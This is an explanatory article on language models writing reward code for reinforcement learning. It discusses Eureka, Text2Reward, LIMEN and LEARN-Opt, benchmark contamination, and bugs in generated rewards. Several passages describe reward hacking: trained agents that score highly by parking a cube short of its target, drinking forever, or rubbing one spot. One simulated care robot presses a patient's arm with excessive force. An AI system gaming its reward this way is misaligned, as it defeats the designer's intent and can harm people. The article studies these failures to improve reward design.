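# Language models writing reward code for reinforcement learning

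## What a reward function does, and why language models came to write them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually favours the actions that brought higher numbers. A second program, the reward function, produces those numbers. For most of the field's history people wrote reward functions by hand. Since 2023 researchers have also used large language models to write them, mostly for simulated robots. The model receives a plain description of the task, writes the reward function as code, and rewrites it based on the training results.

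### A cube in a robot hand

For example, a five-fingered robot hand in a physics simulator might have to turn a cube on its palm to match a target pose, such as red face up and blue face towards the thumb. At each short time step, the simulator holds a state, which here consists of the joint angles, the cube's position, orientation and spin, and the target. The agent outputs an action, here a set of commands to the finger joints, and the simulator computes the next state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

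The reward function takes the state and the action and returns a number, $r_t$ for step $t$. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of these numbers over a whole episode, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its full value, while with $\gamma = 0.8$ it counts for practically nothing. Much of the trouble with rewards comes from the return being a sum.

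The obvious reward for the cube is 1 when the pose matches the target and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, and it matches exactly what the designer wants. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the field's standard textbook, advise designers to reward "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) observes that practitioners seldom follow this advice, because sparse rewards are hard to learn from. An untrained hand moves at random and drops the cube, so attempt after attempt scores 0. While every attempt scores the same, the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one to another. If a lucky attempt does succeed at step 300, the reward doesn't show which of the 300 sets of joint commands helped.

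So designers write dense rewards, which give credit for progress at every step. If $\theta$ is the angle in degrees that the cube still has to turn, a simple dense reward is $1 - \theta/180$. Two failed attempts now get different scores, and the algorithm can improve by moving from the worse one toward the better. This is usually called reward shaping.

It is also easy to get wrong. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 10 for reaching the target and ends the episode there. A hand that parks the cube 10 degrees short collects about 0.94 at every step, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ and no time limit that income is worth about 94. Finishing is worth 10. The designer wrote down two sensible preferences, that closer is better and that finishing is best, and the best policy under the resulting reward never finishes. (Earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend is reward hacking.)

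Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding a term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward does not change which policy is optimal. Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next one and $\Phi$ is any function of the state. If $\Phi$ is the closeness score, parking the cube 10 degrees short brings $0.99 \times 0.94 - 0.94$, a small loss, at every step. But most shaping is ad hoc and has no such guarantee. Booth and colleagues call it typically unsafe, meaning it is likely to change the optimal solution.

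### Reward and fitness

The designer of the cube task cares whether the hand gets the cube to the target, not about the return. A separate measure, the fitness function, records this. If the trained hand succeeds in eight of ten test episodes, its fitness might be 0.8. The agent trains on the reward, and the designer uses the fitness to judge the agent afterwards.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this distinction its formal shape. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, the best-known system for generating reward code, took over the definition almost unchanged. The reward design problem is to find

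$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

In the formula, $R$ is a candidate reward from the set $\mathcal{R}$ of allowed rewards, and $\mathcal{A}_M$ is a learning procedure that trains a policy in the environment $M$ under that reward. The fitness function $F$ scores the trained policy. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in training, since the same reward can yield a good policy on one run and a poor one on the next. In the language-model version, everything in the problem is code, accompanied by a text string describing the task.

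The formula for fitness, $F$, does not include the return. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes the return 1,000 times larger, but the cube moves no better. The hand that stops the cube 10 degrees short earns a return of 94 and has a fitness of zero. $F$ applies only to a trained policy, so it can't be used to grade a reward function by reading it. Evaluating a candidate requires training a policy on it, which takes a lot of compute.

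The formula also includes the learning procedure, so a reward is good or bad only for a given learner. To measure how much this matters, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for a small grid game under different discount factors, then ranked the rewards by the agents' fitness. The rankings at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.8$ had a correlation of 0.07, so a reward's rank at one discount factor barely predicted its rank at the other. With one reward, the agent took roughly 87,000 to 102,000 successful steps over training at $\gamma = 0.8$, but only 5,000 to 20,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

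That game comes from Singh and colleagues, whose experiment with it is a clear example of a good reward that differs from the fitness. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty. Eating relieves its hunger for one step. After drinking, it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry, with no credit for drinking. Singh and colleagues defined a reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and tried 3,240 such rewards, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

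The most literal reward, which was positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best reward penalized the agent more for being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) than for being hungry alone (−0.01), even though fitness did not count thirst. Every reward that did better than the best reward ignoring thirst had a penalty of this sort, and fitness peaked when the difference between the two penalties was 0.04. Some rewards favored relief from thirst so strongly that the agent seldom went thirsty but ate little.

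### How people design rewards

Booth and colleagues gave a version of the same game to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students at four American research universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The table shows one participant's reward alongside the winning reward from 2009.

| State of the agent | Fitness per step | Best reward in the 2009 search | One participant's reward |
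|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 | −0.35 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The participant's numbers seem reasonable as a ranking of how pleasant each state is, but they work badly when added up. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 at every step with no risk, so the optimal policy is to drink forever. This is the same mistake as with the parked cube.

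This was common. With food and water close together, 83% of participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy solved the task, but only 47% submitted one that did so across all layouts. In their spoken comments, 83% discussed how good or bad each state was, while about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. All the available algorithms could have learned from the sparse reward, but 97% of participants shaped it anyway. A one-hour exercise on a toy grid is weak evidence about what a professional team does over months, but the grid was also the easy case, with four numbers to set and a fitness measure that everyone knew.

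The same paper surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, from two universities and the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies. Of these, 22 (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error, a result that later papers on generated rewards cite repeatedly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found a similar practice in its field. Researchers behind eight publications described how they had arrived at their rewards, and in all eight cases they had set up a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the learned policy looked satisfactory.

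The 92% figure usually appears with a second one. Ma and colleagues cite the survey for the claim that 89% of respondents called their own rewards sub-optimal. The survey question was whether respondents had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and they could choose several answers. Four of the 24 answered no, which leaves 20, or 83%. The 89% is probably the share of ticks (31 of 35) that went to one of the "yes" answers. The difference matters little, since most respondents had watched an agent fall short and had then changed something, and seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole in the reward.

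### From search to language models

A computer can take over the trial and error by which people design rewards. Singh and colleagues tested every reward on a coarse grid of values, which is feasible with four numbers but not with forty. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, searched over reward programs instead. Genetic programming keeps a population of small programs and makes new ones by randomly altering and recombining those that score well. Later work under the name AutoRL operated at a larger scale. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, fixed the reward components in advance and had the computer tune them over many training runs.

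According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark paper that rebuilds 14 published methods in a common framework, free search over programs needed many evaluations, while methods that needed fewer worked only within a family of rewards that a person had specified beforehand. Random edits waste evaluations because most changes to a program make no sense. A language model trained on code and ordinary text can make sensible edits. Given the phrase "turn the cube", for example, it can write a term for the angle between the cube and its target on the first try.

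*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first prominent robotics system to use rewards written by a language model. The team observed that language models are bad at writing motor commands, which depend on the particular robot and rarely appear in training text. People's instructions tend to describe outcomes, such as "stand up", rather than motor commands, such as "apply 15 newton-metres to the hip motor". A reward also describes an outcome, so the team had the model translate instructions into rewards and used an optimiser to find the motor commands.

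The translation took two steps, both with GPT-4. One prompt asked the model to fill in a template that described the desired motion in words. A second prompt asked it to turn the description into code, and that code could only set the weights and targets of terms that the researchers had already written:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Here $r_i$ measures how far some quantity is from its target $\psi_i$, the function $n_i$ turns that gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and $w_i$ is the weight of the term. The language model does not write $r_i$. To raise the robot's body, it sets a target height and a weight, and the reward falls as the body moves away from that height.

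The system used model predictive control instead of training a policy. In this method, a planner works out a short sequence of actions that scores well under the reward, the robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again from the new state. The motion appears in real time, so a user can watch it and correct it in words. In one demonstration, four successive instructions got a simulated four-legged robot to stand upright and moonwalk.

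Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a dexterous hand. It solved 90% of them. A rival approach, in which the language model writes a plan out of ready-made skills such as "walk" or "close the hand", solved 50%. The exact gap depends on the researchers' choice of tasks and skills, but the rival approach worked when a task fitted the skills and failed when it needed new movements. The system also did worse without the description step. When the instruction was to open a drawer, the model often wrote a reward for the open drawer but none for moving the hand to the handle, which is the sparse-reward problem again. The team also ran pushing and grasping on a real arm, after adding a term that favoured slow, steady movement.

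Every new robot body needed a new hand-made template. The predefined terms kept the system stable but limited the rewards it could express, ruling out, for example, a reward that changes over time. Yu and colleagues named designing rewards from scratch as the next step.

Others took that step within months. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had the model write free-form dense reward code, with different terms for different stages of a task, and trained policies on it by ordinary reinforcement learning. After training, a person could watch a video of the policy, say what was wrong, and get a revised reward. Ma and colleagues removed the person from this loop with Eureka, which gives the model the simulator's source code, asks for many candidate rewards at once, and feeds training statistics back into the next round. Its rewards beat the expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks,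 a result that prompted most of the later work.

The main alternative to reward code is a learned reward model, a neural network that engineers train to output the reward, using human demonstrations or people's choices between behaviours. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods that rely on human feedback instead of an engineered reward function.

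Most systems that generate reward code now run the same loop. A language model proposes a batch of candidate rewards. An automatic check throws out code that does not run and, in some systems, code that ranks known failures above known successes. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on each remaining reward. A fitness function, a vision-language model looking at images of the behaviour, or a person scores the policies. The system selects one or more of the best candidates, and the language model revises them using a report on how training went. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka, with eight rewards, on a task in which a robot arm presses a button.

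All eight reward functions ran without error. After a million simulated steps of training on each, the best policy pressed the button 89% of the time and the worst never pressed it. Eureka kept the best reward function and gave the language model a summary of how each of that function's components had changed during training. The model then wrote a revised version.

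## What the model is told about the task and the simulator

Before the first training run, the language model works only from its prompt. In Eureka (Ma et al.), the prompt contains a short task description, code describing the simulated environment, an example of the function to write, and a page of rules. Some systems add worked examples.

### The prompt, part by part

The task description can be a single sentence, such as Eureka's for a simulated humanoid, "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". Ma and colleagues copied the official wording from the benchmark's code repository where they could, including its mistakes. For DoorOpenInward, a task in their two-handed benchmark, the official text describes closing an open door, but the fitness code counts a success when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart, meaning the door is open. A model that took the text literally would reward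 the opposite of the task, and only the fitness scores from later rounds could correct the mistake.

A task description can be accurate but ambiguous. In Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues asked for a reward that would make a simulated four-legged robot lie down. The trained robot lay on its back, and someone had to tell the language model which way up the torso should be.

The function signature comes after the task and fixes the reward function's inputs and outputs. Eureka's example takes the positions of an object and a goal. It returns the total reward and a dictionary that lists each reward component by name, because the system later reports to the model how each component changed during training.

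Most of the formatting rules keep the code runnable. The function must compile in TorchScript, a restricted form of Python that runs quickly on graphics processors. The prompt also gives a few general tips, such as passing a reward component through an exponential to keep it within a fixed range. The rule labeled most important in the prompt is that the model may "under no circumstance" introduce input variables that the environment's code doesn't already define.

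Eureka's prompt has no worked examples. Text2Reward keeps a library of instructions paired with reward code known to work. For a new task, it removes the task's own expert reward from the library so that the model cannot copy it, then finds the most similar remaining instruction and puts that one pair in the prompt.

### Three ways to describe a simulator

Eureka describes the environment to the model using the environment's source code. Ma and colleagues remove the reward function, and a script then keeps only the part of the code that computes the agent's observations. The shorter prompt costs less and fits within the model's input limit. It also leaves out the simulator's internal workings, so the same prompt can be used with a different simulator. For the humanoid, about a page of code remains, which computes the torso's position and velocity, the joint angles, the joint forces, the force-sensor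 readings and the direction to a target. The model has to infer what each variable means from its name.

The prompt also worked in another simulator, MuJoCo, where Ma and colleagues changed only one formatting tip. In MuJoCo's version of the humanoid task, the observation is a single array of 376 numbers, with a long comment explaining what each position holds. The policy trained with the generated reward reached a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official human-written reward.

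A script that prunes the simulator's code can leave in more than it seems to, or take out too much. The humanoid code that GPT-4 received computes a variable called `potentials`, the negative distance to the target divided by the time step, and keeps its previous value as well. The difference between the two is the robot's progress, which is how the task measures fitness. The prompt therefore contained both values needed to compute fitness, even though it withheld the reward. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) points out that in the later release of Eureka for the IsaacLab simulator, the fitness still uses `potentials` but the observation function no longer mentions it, so the model never receives the variable that determines its score. How much help the model gets depends on how a programmer happened to divide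 the simulator's code into functions.

Text2Reward replaces the source code with an outline made of Python classes for the robot and the objects, with a type and a comment for each attribute. Xie and colleagues also list helper functions, such as those for computing distances and rotations. The outline is compact and written in a style common in the models' training data, but an expert has to write one by hand for each environment.

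Xie and colleagues used this outline with GPT-4 to generate rewards for 17 manipulation tasks from two benchmarks, ManiSkill2 and Meta-World. On 13 of them, the generated rewards did about as well as rewards written by experts, or better, even though the researchers had tuned the learning algorithm for the experts' rewards. They also generated rewards for six locomotion behaviours, including flips by a one-legged robot, and reported success rates of 94% to 100%. These six had no fitness function, so the researchers watched 100 runs of each and decided together which had succeeded.

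The worked example helped on some tasks and hurt on others. For lifting a cube, the model wrote separate stages for approaching, grasping and lifting when it had the example, and added all the terms together when it did not. For opening a door, the reward written with an example left out the movement of the door, and learning suffered. On the hardest task, stacking one cube on another, the first rewards failed. Two rounds of comments on videos of the robot raised success from zero to nearly 100% when the first prompt had included an example, and by less when it had not. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, using only what a user could see in the video and the learning curve.

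The third option is to give the model a list of names. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a grid world in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. The model receives the names of the available quantities, such as `agent_pos` and `door_state`, and the possible actions. It fills in a template with logical conditions that trigger rewards.

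In this list, an object that is missing or hidden has the value −1, and the agent hides the door when it stands in the doorway. A condition that checks only whether the door is open would therefore fail when the agent walks through. The working condition accepts either "open" or −1. Potteiger and colleagues ran the generated conditions through a logic solver, which searches for situations where they fail and returns any it finds to the model.

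Other lists are much longer. Text2Touch, a system for robot hands with touch sensors, has to offer the model more than 70 variables.

### When the needed variable does not exist

Suppose the instruction is to wash a cup until it is clean. A physics simulator tracks the cup's position, orientation and speed, but not dirt. If the model writes `cup.is_clean` anyway, the code crashes and the system discards the candidate. If the model uses only existing variables, as instructed, it needs a stand-in for cleanliness, such as whether a sponge is touching the cup and moving. A robot can then collect the full reward by rubbing one spot for the whole episode. Otherwise, a person has to add a variable, for example by dividing the cup's surface into 200 patches and marking each one the sponge passes over. That person has then defined "clean", and the model only has to write the easier part of the reward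 code.

Eureka's own benchmark has a case like this. One task is to pour water, simulated as small balls, from a kettle into a bucket. The fitness function checks only whether the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, so an empty kettle held in the right place would pass.

Contact force is a less extreme example, since a simulator computes it anyway, but the environment's code may not expose it. The humanoid code does, so a reward can penalise hard landings. Without it, the reward cannot depend directly on how hard a contact is. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's reference reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

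Ma and colleagues suspect that human designers usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them. They started some searches from the human-written reward instead of from scratch, and on every task they tried this way, the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka, even where the human reward was poor. Their explanation is a guess from a handful of tasks, but it fits the surveys of human reward designers, who tended to make mistakes in how rewards add up.

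### Working from text alone

Eureka needs readable source code and a ready-made fitness function, which a new task may lack. LEARN-Opt, by Cardenoso and Caarls, works without either. Its only inputs are a sentence stating the task and a plain-text description of the system, which lists what each number in the observation and action vectors means and when an episode ends.

LEARN-Opt first calls a language model to turn the description into a table of names, so that the system can identify observation 3, for example, as the speed of the cart. A second call writes eight reward functions. After reinforcement learning has trained a policy on each, LEARN-Opt records the policies' behavior in tables with named columns.

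Next, the language model devises the fitness function. In one prompt, it reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a measurement. In another, it writes code that computes the measurement and ranks the candidates. LEARN-Opt does this three times independently and picks the winner by majority vote. The winning reward and its scores go back to the model for the next of five rounds.

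Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five IsaacLab tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano for both. They ran each system ten times per task and retrained policies on each run's final reward with four new random seeds. They compared the results using fitness measures they had written themselves. Eureka had access to these measures during its search, but LEARN-Opt did not.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, average run | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run |
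|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: error in pole angle (lower is better) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0045 | 0.0056 | 0.0034 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

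The average run of either system did worse than the original hand-written reward on all five tasks, even though each run's final reward had been selected from dozens of candidates. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that automated reward design has high variance and that users should run it several times and keep the best result.

The much better results in the best-run columns overstate how well both systems perform, because each best run was chosen for its score on the same four seeds that the table averages, so some of its lead is luck. The bigger problem for LEARN-Opt is that Cardenoso and Caarls identified its best run using their own fitness measures, and a user who had such measures would not need a system that invents them. Supplying those measures to LEARN-Opt during the search raised its average on the ant from 5.30 to 7.01 and reduced its average quadcopter distance from 0.75 to 0.46.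 The cartpole result got slightly worse, and the average run still did not beat the original reward on any task.

The claim to need no source code is true only of the language model. IsaacLab has no official documentation for these environments, so Cardenoso and Caarls wrote the descriptions by adapting the documentation of a similar benchmark and filling in the gaps from IsaacLab's source code.

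That work may have helped on the cabinet task, where Eureka nearly always failed. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute the failures to a mismatch between the task sentence and the code that Eureka gave the model. In the sentence, the robot's task is to open the cabinet door, but the fitness function measures how far a drawer has opened.

### Choosing what the policy observes

The reward function runs only during training, so it can use exact quantities that a real robot could not sense. The policy's inputs, however, must be available whenever the robot acts, and all the systems so far leave them as the environment's designers set them. If the reward depends on the location of an object that the policy cannot locate, training can fail however good the reward is.

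Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, have the model write one function that turns the simulator state into the policy's observations and another that computes the reward. The prompt in their system, LIMEN, lists the available state fields and includes some general advice, such as "Avoid reward hacking and misleading proxies". Each search tries 30 pairs of functions, one at a time, and trains three policies on each. The only score is the policies' success rate. Later prompts include an earlier pair to improve on, the best pairs so far and recent failures.

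Jaswal and colleagues tested LIMEN on five tasks they designed. Three were grid worlds of increasing difficulty, where an agent had to pick up an object or place it next to another. In the other two, a simulated four-legged Go1 robot had to stay in place while being shoved, and a simulated Panda arm had to follow a moving target to within 2 centimetres. The team compared LIMEN with versions that searched over only the reward or only the observations, and retrained each winner with ten new seeds.

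Searching over rewards alone reached 19% success in the medium grid world and 1% in the hard one, while LIMEN reached 99% and 85%. The default observation in these worlds is a small patch of the grid around the agent, which doesn't explicitly include the objects' positions relative to each other. On the arm, searching over observations alone never succeeded, because the policy was still learning from a sparse reward. Searching over rewards alone reached 70% there, compared with 45% for LIMEN, whose lower score Jaswal and colleagues attribute to needlessly complicated observations. They argue for searching over both because each single search failed completely on at least one task and LIMEN did not.

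The results come from one search per task, but the outcome can vary widely between searches. On the easy and medium grid worlds, all five repeated searches found good solutions. On the hard one, two reached 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%.

LIMEN also makes the dependence on the simulator worse in one respect, by giving the policy information that a real robot wouldn't have. The state fields for the Go1 include the force of the current shove, which a real robot dog has no sensor for, and the best observation function passes it to the policy. For the arm, the policy gets the target's future positions and the frequencies of its path, which wouldn't be known in advance for a real target. Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on privileged information. It would have been harmless in a reward function, but a policy that depends on it cannot run outside the simulator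 without some way to estimate the missing numbers.

### Reward code over what a camera sees

In Text2Reward, the reward code uses exact positions from the simulator, and only the trained policy relies on a camera. When Xie and colleagues ran their policies on a real robot arm, an image-segmentation model outlined each object, a depth camera measured its visible surface, and the system estimated the object's position from the resulting partial point cloud.

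Another approach is to write the reward from the start in terms of quantities that a camera can measure. *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation with VLM-Generated Iterative Keypoint Rewards* (2025) introduces IKER, which first marks points, called keypoints, on the objects in the scene. A vision-language model receives the keypoints, a person's command and a record of what the robot has done so far, and writes code that computes a reward from the keypoints. The system then rebuilds the real scene in simulation, trains a policy there on this reward and runs the policy on the real robot. An earlier system, ReKep, also has a vision-language model write Python functions over tracked 3D keypoints, but it uses them as constraints on the robot's motion and does not train a policy.

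With keypoints, nobody has to list the variables beforehand. If the command concerns a shoe that no benchmark included, the keypoints on the shoe become the variables. However, everything has to be expressed as positions of points. That works for putting the shoe on a rack, but keypoints don't directly measure how hard the gripper is squeezing, and they wouldn't make it any easier to check whether the cup from the earlier example is dirty.

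Positions from cameras also contain errors that simulator state doesn't. Kumar (2026), in *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, describes typical ones in a system where a language model writes the robot's controller instead of its reward. In one case, the code that converted image positions into 3D positions had a sign error that reversed one coordinate. In another, the arm stopped too high because the depth camera measures an object's visible surface, not its centre. A reward function computed from the same measurements would contain the same errors, and training would teach the policy to reach the wrong place.

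### Whether the model has seen the answer

Much of the evidence comes from public benchmarks whose repositories contain the expert reward for each task. Even if the prompt leaves that reward out, the model may have seen it in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists scraped repository files as a common route of contamination, along with blog posts and teaching materials that explain the solutions. If the model partly remembers the expert rewards, its benchmark results would overstate how well it would do on a new robot.

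Ma and colleagues' first argument against this is that both of their benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. This is a fair defence of the original experiment, though they acknowledge that researchers had used many of the tasks for years in other simulators. The argument does not cover Text2Reward's results on Meta-World, which was public by 2020. It also does not cover newer models, whose training data may also include Eureka's own prompts and rewards, since Ma and colleagues promised to publish them.

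The Eureka paper's second argument comes from comparing its rewards with human-written ones. For each policy trained on a Eureka reward, the paper computes the value the human-written reward would have given at every training step, then correlates those values with the Eureka reward's. Most Eureka rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones while performing better, and a few correlated negatively. The correlation was lowest on the hardest tasks. This is good evidence against copying, but it can't exclude looser kinds of memory, such as knowing from a tutorial which variables matter for a running robot.

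New tasks are a stronger test. Eureka's rewards trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, a task that was not in the benchmark. Text2Reward's six locomotion behaviours had no expert reward to compare with, but two of them involved making standard simulated robots move forward, and the benchmark already includes a reward for that.

LIMEN's tasks were new, and Jaswal and colleagues also tested the model without a search, asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 30 independent answers to the same prompt on each of four tasks. The answers' average success rate was 2.1% in the medium grid world, against 97% for the best pair found by the search. It was 0.8% against 76% in the hard grid world, 21.5% against 55% on the Go1, and 10.9% against 67% on the arm. Even the best of the 30 answers fell well short on every task. The model evidently did not have a solution in memory, so recall alone can't explain LIMEN's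 results. The test was harder than Eureka's, though, because the model had to write the observations as well as the reward.

Cardenoso and Caarls's results suggest that familiarity may not help much either. Balancing a pole on a cart is one of the most common exercises in reinforcement learning and must have appeared many times in GPT-4.1 nano's training data, but the model's average final reward was still slightly worse than the standard one.

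A more direct test would be to rename the variables and restructure the code while keeping the task the same. If the rewards got much worse, the model had been relying on recognising the benchmark. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this kind of rewriting as an easy way to reduce contamination in coding benchmarks. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Cardenoso and Caarls nor Jaswal and colleagues tried it on reward code. The closest test is Eureka's run on the MuJoCo humanoid, where the variables are unnamed positions in an array. But the comment above the array explains each position, and that humanoid is among the most widely used environments in the field.

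## Inside a generated reward program

The program that the model returns is usually short. It reads a few simulator variables, turns each into a score and combines the scores, most often as a weighted sum. Ma and colleagues print an example for the task of turning a cube in a simulated hand. Their figure overlays two versions of one program to show how Eureka edits its rewards, so old and new lines stand next to each other. Pulled apart, the versions are:

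| Component | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | exp(−20*e*) | exp(−30*e*) |
| Fingertip distance | *d* | exp(−10*d*), clamped to between 0 and 1 |
| Spin penalty | none | exp(−5(*ω* − 0.5)) if *ω* is above 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Total | rotation + distance | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin penalty |

Here *e* is the rotation error, *d* is the distance in metres from the cube to the nearest fingertip, and *ω* is the cube's speed of rotation in radians per second.

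### Errors and exponentials

The simulator stores each orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers. The program multiplies the cube's quaternion by the target's, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is 1 when the two quaternions match. To get the error, the program subtracts 1 from the dot product, drops the sign and halves the result. A dot product of 0.9 therefore gives an error of 0.05, meaning the cube still has to turn about 52 degrees.

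The reward should rise as the error *e* falls, and the exponential exp(−*ke*) does this while keeping the score between 0 and 1. The constant *k*, named temperature in the programs, sets how quickly the score drops off. With an error of 0.05, the rotation term is 0.37 at temperature 20 and 0.22 at temperature 30. At 6 degrees, roughly where the benchmark counts a success, it is about 0.98 in both versions. Raising the temperature therefore increased the hand's gain from turning the cube through those last degrees from about 0.62 to 0.76. It also weakened the signal further out. At 90 degrees the term is 0.05 in the first version and 0.01 in the revised one, and at 180 degrees it is practically zero in both.

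Eureka's prompt requires a named temperature variable for each exponential, so that a later revision can adjust it. But in another cube program, which Ma and colleagues print unedited, the exponential contains a fixed 20. The next line sets `rotation_temp` to 20, but nothing uses that variable, so changing it would have no effect. In a program for the running humanoid, the temperature divides instead of multiplying, so raising it flattens the curve.

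The rotation term also has a bug. Every orientation has two quaternions, one the negative of the other. If the simulator holds the negative one, a cube in exactly the right pose has a dot product of −1, an error of 1 and a reward of practically zero. The usual fix is to take the absolute value of the dot product before subtracting. A third cube program from Eureka gets the same geometry wrong in a different way. Its rotation term gives 1.0 both for a dot product of 1 and for a cube that is half a turn off, but 1.65 for a dot product of −1. The highest reward therefore goes to a correct pose, apparently by accident, and the policy trained on this program did better than one trained on the human-written reward.

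The fingertip term had the wrong sign in the first version, at least as printed. It added the distance, so the reward was slightly higher when the fingers were farther from the cube. The revised term is an exponential that falls with distance, from 0.61 at 5 centimetres to 0.37 at 10. It is clamped between 0 and 1, but the clamp has no effect because an exponential of a negative number is already in that range.

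Clamps matter when the exponent is positive. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet drawer includes exp(20*x*), where *x* is how far the drawer has opened. That term is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,400 when it reaches 0.39, the threshold for success. The other two terms never exceed 1, so by then almost all the reward comes from the drawer term. A clamp at 1 would have made this term constant, and it was the only one that measured the task. Ma and colleagues list the program among those that beat the human reward by a wide margin.

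### The spin penalty

The last component is supposed to discourage the hand from spinning the cube too fast, but its penalty gets smaller as the cube spins faster. The penalty is zero below 0.5 radians per second and largest just above that threshold. At 0.6 radians per second it is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. At 2.5, which is more than a third of a turn per second, it is exp(−10), or about 0.00005.

The effect on the total is easy to work out for a cube that is 52 degrees off target with a fingertip 5 centimetres away:

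| Speed of the cube (radians per second) | Rotation | Distance | Spin penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.00005 | 0.29 |

The program penalises only a narrow band of moderate speeds, so a fast cube receives as much reward as a still one, and a policy already in that band could escape the penalty by speeding up. Subtracting the exponential from 1 would have made the penalty match its name, rising from 0.39 at a speed of 0.6 to almost exactly 1 at 2.5.

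The unedited cube program mentioned above acquired the same inverted penalty in its next revision, with a threshold of 5 and a temperature of 10, so this is not a typing error in the figure. The revised reward scored 10.43 consecutive successes, compared with 9.29 before. Eureka trains only one policy per candidate during its search, so the difference may be chance, and a penalty confined to such a narrow band of speeds may hardly have affected training. The result still shows that a reward can contain a backwards term and get a good score.

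The weights set how much each term counts relative to the others, and only their ratios matter. In the revised program, one point of rotation reward counts as much as five thirds of a point of fingertip reward. Weights help little if the terms differ greatly in size. The humanoid program added exp(*v*), where *v* is forward speed, to a posture term that stayed around 3.3. The speed term reached 235, and the next revision divided *v* by 5 to shrink the term.

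The cube program stores the unweighted values of its reward components in a dictionary. At 0.6 radians per second, the dictionary therefore contains a spin penalty of 0.61, although the penalty lowers the total reward by only 0.12. Eureka reports these unweighted values to the model.

### Rewards in stages

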